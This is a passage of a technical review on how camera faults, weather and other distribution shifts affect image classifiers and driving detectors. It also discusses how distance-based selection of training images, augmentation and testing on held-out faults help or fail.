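Accuracy often fell sharply. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was 86.3% accurate on the original photographs but averaged 50.2% across the manual settings. Its accuracy was 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting. Automatic exposure gave lower accuracy than the average manual setting for eight of the eleven classifiers tested. A network can therefore perform badly on images from a camera that is working as designed.

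Existing detectors of unusual inputs did not work well on these images. Baek and colleagues tested five of them with EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier. The methods that the paper shows in detail clearly separated ordinary photographs from pictures of textures, which contain none of the known objects, but their scores for the ImageNet-ES images ranged from familiar to unfamiliar. Some spread is appropriate because the images range from nearly perfect to unreadable, so the researchers also checked whether the scores matched the classifier's mistakes. An old, simple method that uses only the classifier's highest class probability matched the mistakes fairly well. A newer method, ViM, was the best at recognising new kinds of object but among the worst at matching mistakes. Its scores rose towards "familiar" as accuracy approached zero.

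ViM is the closest of the five methods to a distance score. It combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far an embedding lies outside the main directions in which the training embeddings vary. Baek and colleagues attribute its errors to an inability to recognise unseen features. Another possible cause is that an almost black image activates few features, which makes its embedding short and this distance small. The result suggests that plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances may have similar problems, but neither was among the five methods tested.

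Training on real variation did help. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on different sets of images and tested each version on the original images, software-corrupted images (ImageNet-C) and the test half of ImageNet-ES. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning images | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, cropped and flipped | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
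| The same with strong software augmentation | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half replaced by ImageNet-ES images | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Both changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Software augmentation raised accuracy on software corruptions by 6.4 points but slightly lowered it on real photographs. Adding ImageNet-ES images raised accuracy on real photographs by 6.2 points. However, the added images came from the same camera, screen and room as the test images, though the pictures and settings differed. The researchers also chose the added images at random after removing unrecognisable ones, so the gain supports including real variation in the training data but doesn't show that selecting images by distance helps.

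The experiment differs from real driving in several ways. It tests classification, not detection. Because the camera photographs a flat, still screen, bad settings can't cause two of their common effects, motion blur from a slow shutter and background blur from a wide aperture. The camera also had no broken parts, so the experiment doesn't test hardware faults.

Later work has made the photographs more realistic. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses photographs of printed pictures instead of a screen. Printed pictures reflect light, as most objects on a road do, whereas a screen emits its own. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the dataset has six lighting conditions instead of two, and 192,000 test images instead of 64,000.

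The capture procedure can change an image too. Even at its best setting, ResNet-50 scored six points lower on the photographed screen than on the originals, and some of that gap may come from photographing a screen. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) compares 20 of the pictures across four capture set-ups to separate this effect from those of light and sensor.

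### Fog, noise and white patches in street scenes

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) tested distance scores on street scenes. They averaged the features of the U3HS segmentation network over each image and measured how unusual the result was compared with the Cityscapes training images. One score used a Gaussian mixture, and another used the distance to the 50th-nearest training image.

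The table shows how well the Gaussian mixture separated three densities of artificial fog from clear images. It also shows the mean IoU, on a scale of 0 to 100, of U3HS and a second segmentation network, P2F. The visibility figures follow from the standard fog model.

| Fog density | Visibility | AUROC | Mean IoU, U3HS | Mean IoU, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.678 | 58.8 | 75.8 |
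| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.872 | 56.2 | 73.6 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.985 | 51.9 | 68.5 |

The densest fog was easy to recognise and lowered the networks' accuracy the most, while the thinnest was hard to recognise and lowered it less. Schmidt and colleagues report strong correlations between the score's performance and the networks' accuracy, but from only three fog levels. Any measure that changes steadily with fog density would correlate strongly with accuracy in such a test.

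A second test did not follow this pattern. The researchers added the same fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of street scenes with unexpected obstacles on the road. Denser fog increased the distance, raising AUROC from 0.61 to 0.88, but it did not hurt both networks. P2F's average precision in finding the obstacles rose slightly, from 66.6 without fog to 69.6 in the densest fog, while U3HS's fell from 55.8 to 50.1.

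The score also responded strongly to harmless differences. It separated the bad-weather images of ACDC from Cityscapes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but it did just as well on A2D2, a driving dataset the researchers included as an example of a minor domain change. Images from a new camera or town may therefore look as unusual as images of a snowstorm, and a selection rule could use much of its budget on them.

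Schmidt and colleagues simulated sensor faults with random noise and white boxes. They added Gaussian noise at 50 strengths, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.01. Stronger noise was almost always easier to recognise, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between strength and AUROC. They do not report the AUROC values, so it is unclear how strong the noise had to be before the score became useful. The noise was also very faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the strongest noise typically changed a pixel by less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. Becker and colleagues found that at much higher strengths, the distance from clean images could fall as noise increased.

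The white boxes came in 20 sizes, covering 0.7% to 11.9% of the image, and larger boxes were again easier to recognise. Above that range, recognition was perfect. The researchers left out smaller boxes because the score did not register them reliably. They also did not measure how much the noise or the boxes harmed segmentation, so this part of the study does not show which faults are dangerous.

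Distance-based selection can miss a fault for four separate reasons, each with its own remedy.

### The embedding hardly changes

If a workshop resets a camera's colour gains incorrectly, every image can come out with an orange tint. A network trained with random colour changes may give the tinted images nearly the same embeddings as untinted ones. If that network is the detector itself, the tint may do little harm. Harm is more likely when the embeddings come from another network, because the detector may rely on colours that the other network was trained to ignore.

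The remedy is to measure something that the fault does change. For a tint, it may be enough to compare a car's average ratio of red to blue over a day's driving with the same car's ratio on earlier days. For blur or noise, an embedding trained on image degradations works better.

Some faults are not visible in a single image. If vibration turns a camera by one degree, the picture looks normal and the detector's boxes are still correct in the image, so its mAP does not change. But if a pedestrian is 50 metres ahead, the car now places them about 0.9 metres too far to one side. No selection of training images can correct this error. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against one another, for example by comparing the edges in the image with those in the lidar data.

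Frozen or delayed video is similar. The images look normal, so $p(x)$ barely changes, but they no longer match the road. The longest delay in the fault-injection software is eight frames, or 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Checks on timestamps and frame order can catch this. A frozen picture is even easier to catch, because random sensor noise makes consecutive raw frames from a working camera differ, even when the car is standing still.

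### The fault is small but hides a pedestrian

Schmidt and colleagues excluded some white boxes from their study, which leaves a serious gap. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so the smallest box they kept, at 0.7% of the image, covers about 14,700. On a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide takes up about 85 by 30 pixels at a distance of 40 metres, or 0.12% of the image. A splash of mud just large enough to hide that pedestrian would be about a sixth the size of the smallest box tested.

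As with a water drop on the lens, averaging hides the change. If the mud moves the features of one of 400 grid cells by 20 units, the average moves by only 0.05. The remedy is to score each cell separately and use the highest score:

$$D_{\max}(x)=\max_{i}\ d\big(f_i(x),R_i\big)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the embedding of cell $i$, $R_i$ contains the embeddings of the same cell in the reference images, and $d$ is any of the usual distances. In the example, the score rises by about 20 units instead of 0.05.

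Taking the highest of 400 scores also increases false alarms. If each cell raises a false alarm in 1% of clean images, independently of the others, 98% of clean images will contain at least one. To keep the rate for whole images at 5%, each cell could raise a false alarm in only about one clean image in 7,800. Mud stays in the same cell while the road moves past, so a system can reduce false alarms by waiting until a cell has looked unusual for several seconds before treating it as dirty.

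Selecting muddy images for training may teach the detector not to mistake mud for an object, but it still can't detect objects that the mud hides. The direct remedy is a clean lens or a second camera that covers the same area.

### The fault is already in the reference set

Suppose one car in the fleet drove for a week with condensation behind its lens, and 30 of its images are among the 12,000 in the reference set. If the score is the distance to the 10th-nearest reference image, a new image with the same condensation will probably be close to ten of those 30 and so count as familiar. If the score uses the 50th-nearest image, as Schmidt and colleagues did, this takes 50 such images in the reference set instead of ten.

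A selection system can cause this problem by itself if it adds accepted images to its reference set, as Lindberg's filters do. Images from a camera with a dirty lens get high scores, so the filter accepts many of them. After the next refresh of the reference set, the dirt may look normal.

Schmidt and colleagues build the same effect into their definition of a corner case, which is an image-label pair whose probability is close to zero in the training data. A type of weather or fault stops being a corner case once the training set includes it. This definition makes sense for finding gaps in a dataset, but 30 images may be far too few for a detector to learn from.

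Developers can address this by keeping two reference sets. They can use the first, which contains all the training images, to find types of image that the detector has not seen. They can use the second, which contains only images from inspected cameras, to check whether a camera is healthy, much like the pristine prototype of Becker and colleagues. If an image is close to the training set but far from the inspected-camera set, the detector has trained on similar faults. Developers should then measure the detector's accuracy on labelled images with that fault before deciding that it needs no more such images.

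### The pool contains no example

A selection rule can only choose from the images it has. If one car in 1,000 has a cracked camera lens at any given time and the pool comes from 50 cars, there is a 95% chance that none of them has a cracked lens. The rule will still use its whole budget on snow, tunnels or whatever else is most distant, and the scores will not show that cracked lenses are missing.

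Recording more hours with the same 50 cars would help little. The pool would need images from about 3,000 cars to have a 95% chance of including at least one cracked lens. Even 3,000 cars might not be enough if the recording software discards images from cameras with known faults. That rule is sensible for ordinary data collection, but it removes the images needed here.

Developers can remedy this by creating the missing examples. Fault-injection software can produce thousands of cracked-lens images that keep their original labels, although the cracks may look unlike real ones. Developers can also stage real faults by driving with a scratched spare lens, a fogged protective window or a camera set slightly out of focus. If they can make only a few such recordings, it is better to train on the simulated faults and keep the recordings for testing, because a test on simulated cracks would not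 show whether the detector can handle a real one.

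## When training for one shift fails on another

A distance score can select images that help with one shift but not with others. Suppose it ranks the foggy images in the pool highly, people label them, and the retrained detector does much better in fog. That detector may still do no better, or even worse, with a dirty lens or a noisy sensor.

### Equal distance, different direction

In the earlier fog example, the brightness difference between a dark car and the road fell from 0.4 to 0.09 at 50 metres. A detector trained on fog can learn to amplify such faint differences, in effect multiplying them by about four. On a clear but noisy image, the same amplification turns random variation of 0.05 into 0.2, half the car's contrast without fog. A real network has no single amplifier like this, but training on any condition rewards it for undoing particular changes in the image. Those corrections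 may be useless or harmful when the image changes in a different way.

Distance from clean images cannot distinguish such cases. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places clean images at (0, 0), foggy ones at (4, 0) and noisy ones at (0, 4). The foggy and noisy images both score 4, but they are 5.7 apart, so the foggy images are farther from the noisy ones than the clean images are. Rainy images at (3.2, 2.4) also score 4 but are only 2.5 from the foggy ones, so fog training is more likely to help on rainy images. If the pool holds 900 foggy and 20 noisy images with this score, a random draw of 100 of these contains about 98 foggy and 2 noisy images.

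Which shift looks larger also depends on the network. Xie and colleagues measured how much simulated snow and motion blur changed the way features occur together in two backbones. In ResNet, the relative change was 11.47 for snow and 2.10 for blur, while in VoVNet it was 4.17 and 5.43. The change in raw pixel values is no better a guide to how much accuracy a detector will lose. Motion blur changed the distribution of pixel values less than any other corruption but still reduced accuracy a lot, while brightness and fog changed it more and reduced accuracy the least.

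### Two kinds of noise

The clearest failure of transfer comes from image classification. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks similar to ResNet-50 to sort images into 16 everyday categories, each network on a different distortion. The networks consistently beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

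Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the others unchanged. The two look much alike to people, but the best way to remove them differs. If nine neighbouring pixels have a true brightness of 0.5 and salt-and-pepper noise turns two of them white and one black, their median is still 0.5, but their mean is 0.56. If uniform noise shifts all nine instead, probably none keeps its true value, and the mean is usually the better estimate. A network that has learned something like a median would therefore gain less from it on uniform noise. This is one possible explanation, which Geirhos and colleagues did not test.

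Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks were each trained on eight distortions, including one of the two kinds of noise, and became accurate on all eight. On the other kind of noise, they scored only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and above 70% for a specialist. The test was severe because the uniform-noise images were also grey and had only 30% of their original contrast. The networks were also never trained on combinations of distortions, since each training image had only one type.

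### Similarity between training and test corruptions

If direction matters, training on one corruption should help most with others that change the image in similar ways. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this idea. They represent an image change $t$, such as a blur, by the average shift it causes in a network's features:

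$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the embedding of a clean image $x$ and $\hat f(t(x))$ that of its altered copy. The difference records both the size and the direction of the shift. The distance from a set $A$ of training changes to a test corruption $c$ is then

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where the average covers random versions of the corruption. Only the nearest training change counts. In the earlier example, a half-and-half mix of fog and noise has its average at (2, 2), which is 2.8 from the noise. By the minimum, the distance is zero, because the mix contains noise.

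The minimum matched the networks' behaviour better. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on noisy images stayed low until almost no noise was left in the mixture. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, using 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, which is a problem for driving because detectors lose so much accuracy in the dark.

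Similarity can also make a method look more general than it is. Mintun and colleagues built a second test from ten corruptions that differ greatly from the 15 in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of corrupted photographs. They made the two tests equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows classification error in percent, so lower is better.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
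|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix (overlaid combinations of simple changes) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Compared with ordinary training, Patch Gaussian reduced error on ImageNet-C by 8.8 points and AugMix by 8.9. On the new test, Patch Gaussian reduced error by only 1.1 points, while AugMix reduced it by 5.3. Almost all of Patch Gaussian's improvement on the new test came from two of the ten corruptions. Without those two, the error would have been 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 57.4% with ordinary training.

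### From artificial corruptions to real photographs

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 networks and found little or no transfer in most cases. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) found clear transfer to some real shifts and concluded that artificial benchmarks are useful stand-ins for real ones.

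The two groups measured different things. Taori and colleagues wanted to exclude gains that a network would get simply from being more accurate in general. They defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on ordinary test images, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on shifted ones, and $\beta$ predicts the second from the first using standard networks. If standard networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 68% on the shifted images, a network that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

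They also tested different shifts. The first five rows of the table come from Taori and colleagues, and the last four come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Real images | What changes | Benefit from training on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | A new collection of similar photographs | Little or none |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | Little or none |
| Video frames, two datasets | Video instead of photographs | Some, on one dataset |
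| Worst of several neighbouring frames, same two datasets | Tiny differences between frames | Little overall |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Little or none |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | Large |
| Real Blurry Images | 1,000 blurry photographs | Clear |
| Storefronts | Country, year or camera | Hardly any |
| Fashion photographs | Size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom | Hardly any |

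The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2% with DeepAugment and AugMix. Taori and colleagues later found that the same method gave a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also found shifts where nothing they tried helped much. Their storefront classifier had an error of 27.2% in North America and 56.7% in France, and the best augmentation only lowered the French error to 55.4%.

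Mintun and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that artificial corruptions help with real shifts that look similar to them. Training on artificial blur could therefore help with real blur, but none of the common corruptions resembles French architecture. The video results fit this explanation. Robustness to artificial corruptions had correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 with effective robustness on frames from the two video datasets, compared with 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet. Video frames often contain blur and compression, and training a ResNet-50 on compressed images raised its accuracy on one of the video datasets by 6.3 points. The same study found that training on one artificial corruption usually gave little protection against others.

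For driving, both general conclusions go too far. Taori and colleagues did not test real weather or camera faults, so their results do not show that artificial fog is useless in real fog. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only one common camera problem, blur, which is weak evidence for trusting artificial snow or noise. Of their tests, the fashion one comes closest to a dirty lens because it includes heavily covered clothing. Erasing random rectangles from the training images raised mAP there from 41.2 to 42.6 out of 100, about the same gain as on ordinary test images, so it gave no special protection. Strong software augmentation also did not help the classifier that Baek and colleagues tested on real changes to camera settings.

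Taori and colleagues found that larger and more varied training datasets were the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent, even with up to 1,000 times as much data. They also trained separately on random subsets of ImageNet, from half down to one thirty-second of its size. More images raised accuracy but not effective robustness. This supports adding new kinds of images rather than more of the same, though the experiment used random subsets and didn't test a selection method.

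### Detectors in real rain and at night

These studies are several years old and concern classification, but *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Detector tests need careful interpretation because many, including the lidar test by Han and colleagues, use the same corruptions for training and testing.

RoboBEV includes a more demanding test with real weather. Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, which estimates 3D boxes from single camera images, on dry scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and tested it on scenes with real rain. They also trained it on daytime scenes and tested it on night scenes. In each case they compared ordinary training with training that included artificially corrupted images. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

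| Training and test scenes | NDS, ordinary | NDS, with corruptions | mAP, ordinary | mAP, with corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, tested on dry | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| Dry, tested on rain | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.215 | 0.227 |
| Day, tested on day | 0.387 | 0.388 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| Day, tested on night | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.027 |

In rain, training on the corrupted images recovered about 15% of the drop in NDS without lowering the score in dry weather. The benchmark's eight simulated corruptions include fog and snow but not rain, so this is a modest sign of transfer to a related condition. Xie and colleagues had no detector trained on real rain for comparison, so some of the drop may come from rainy scenes being harder in other ways. They also give only one result for each setting, so the 0.01 gain is uncertain.

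Despite the 45.8% relative gain in NDS at night, the detector remained almost useless there, with an mAP still below 0.03. NDS gives half its weight to mAP and half to a set of error measures. About seven eighths of the gain came from the error measures, mainly from better estimates of size and attributes.

Gains were much larger on simulated corruptions. The table shows the average NDS of the five top-down models that Xie and colleagues trained with and without corrupted images.

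| Test images | Ordinary training | With corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.446 | 0.439 |
| Snow | 0.227 | 0.375 |
| Motion blur | 0.281 | 0.393 |
| Darkness | 0.263 | 0.362 |
| Fog | 0.374 | 0.409 |
| Crashed cameras | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Lost frames | 0.286 | 0.280 |

Training recovered about two thirds of the loss in simulated snow, compared with 15% for FCOS3D in real rain. The models and conditions differ, but the gap is a reason not to assume that results on simulated weather will hold in real weather. FogDrive's large gains have the same limitation, since all its detectors had simulated fog in both their training and test data.

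The models hardly improved on crashed cameras and lost frames, even though the training images apparently included these faults too. Unlike snow, a dead camera leaves no trace of a car in the image for a detector to learn from. Changing the training procedure helped more. When a model called PETR first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, its NDS with crashed cameras rose from 0.235 to 0.276. RESBev similarly uses earlier frames to fill in what is missing.

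### An average that hides the harm

A detector can get worse under one condition while its average improves. For example, if developers select training images for rain and fog, the detector might miss a larger share of objects in one of those conditions even though it misses a smaller share on average.

| Condition | Share of driving | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 10% | 11% |
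| Rain | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Fog | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Average | | 22% | 16.5% |

The detector gets slightly worse in clear weather, but the average miss rate falls by a quarter, from 22% to 16.5%. Suppose that 20% of all driving is done with a soiled lens, which the developers did not consider, and that the miss rate in that condition rises from 45% to 50%. If the other 80% of driving keeps the averages in the table, the overall miss rate still falls, from 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 45 = 26.6% to 0.8 × 16.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 23.2%. Even a test that included soiled lenses would not show the harm if it reported only the average.

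The overall miss rate could keep falling even if the harm were much greater. If lenses were soiled in 20% of driving, the miss rate with soiled lenses could rise from 45% to 67% before the overall rate stopped falling. If they were soiled in less than 9% of driving, the detector could miss every object seen through them and the overall rate would still fall.

Real results show the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which trains the network on noise, lowered the average error on Mintun and colleagues' ten dissimilar CIFAR-10 corruptions from 27.1% to 23.8%, but it raised the error on one of them, transverse chromatic aberration, from 42.9% to 59.5%. This corruption imitates a lens defect that shifts colours sideways relative to one another. With AugMix instead, the error on it fell to 19.2%.

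### A wider mix of training images

One remedy is to divide the budget among several directions instead of selecting only the images with the largest distances. In the two-dimensional example, developers could group the high-scoring images by direction, then take all 20 noisy ones and 80 foggy ones. That is 18 fewer foggy images than in a random draw. The loss is probably small, because the gains from adding images of one condition shrink quickly, as Xu's experiment with night images showed.

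The classification results give mixed support for this approach. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar changes to a training mix did little harm as long as the mix also included one similar to the test distortion. Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks on eight distortions gave almost no protection against a ninth. A wide mix makes it more likely, but not certain, that some training images will resemble the next fault.

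A small share of a mix can also mean very few images. One percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 500 in each pass through the data, but one percent of a 2,000-image labelling budget is 20. Software can easily generate more corrupted images, but training on a broad mix of corruptions can lower accuracy on clean ones. In Xie and colleagues' test, PETR's clean NDS fell from 0.455 to 0.426, while two of the other four models improved slightly.

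### Choosing part of the budget at random

Developers can also set aside part of the budget for a random draw, which does not depend on any assumption about the shift, but this gives up some of the gain from selection. In the earlier matched-budget example, selected images added seven points at night and the same number of random images added four. If gains were proportional to the number of images, a budget with 20% random images would add 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 points, 0.6 less than selection alone.

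A random share usually finds moderately rare faults but often misses very rare ones. If 1% of the pool shows a soiled lens, 400 random images will contain about four examples, with a 2% chance of none. If only one image in 1,000 shows the fault, the chance of none is 67%. Four examples are too few to teach a detector much. They are mainly useful because a person labeling them may notice a problem that the distance score ranked low, and developers can then search the pool for similar images.

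Developers can also test the current detector on the random images before adding them to the training set. This gives an unbiased estimate of the detector's miss rate on the pool, which they cannot get from images chosen for their distance.

### Testing on faults left out of training

Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting types of corruption into separate sets for training, tuning and testing, just as one would split a dataset. The test types should shift the data in a different direction from the training types, not just have different names.

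For selection, developers could divide the known faults into, say, five families and train five detectors, each without a different family. They can then compare each detector's misses on its missing family with those of the detector before selection. This gives only a rough idea of what might happen with a new fault, because five families are a small sample of the ways a camera can fail. The final detector can then train on all five families. This takes six training runs instead of one, and six more if developers also want a random-choice baseline for each.

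Each test set must also be large enough to detect harm. With 200 objects seen through a soiled lens, a miss rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of 5 points, so a rise from 45% to 50% could not be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 objects, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points. Testing both detectors on the same objects usually reduces this error, while taking many objects from the same drive increases it. Developers should set the largest acceptable rise in misses for each condition before they see the results, so that they don't accept a larger rise in one condition because the average is good.

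### Collecting real faults after deployment

Even a careful mix of images will leave out some faults, so developers also need to collect images from cars in use. Some cars in a large fleet will have rare faults. If one car in 1,000 has a cracked lens at any given time, a fleet of 100,000 has about 100 such cars. Taking 20 varied frames from each would give developers 2,000 real examples to label, so they wouldn't have to rely on simulated cracks.

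The serious drawback is that those cars have already put people at risk by driving with the fault. Collection can improve only the next version of the detector. In the meantime, the car needs other safeguards, such as a check that detects damaged images and makes the car slow down or stop. Uploading and labelling images also costs money and raises privacy questions.

Choosing which frames to upload can bring back the original problem. If cars send only frames with high distance scores, developers will never receive the frozen images or images with small patches of dirt that those scores miss. Workshop reports, disagreements between sensors and a small random sample of ordinary driving can fill some of these gaps. Once real cracked-lens images enter the training set, a cracked lens no longer counts as a held-out fault, so the next round of testing needs a different one.
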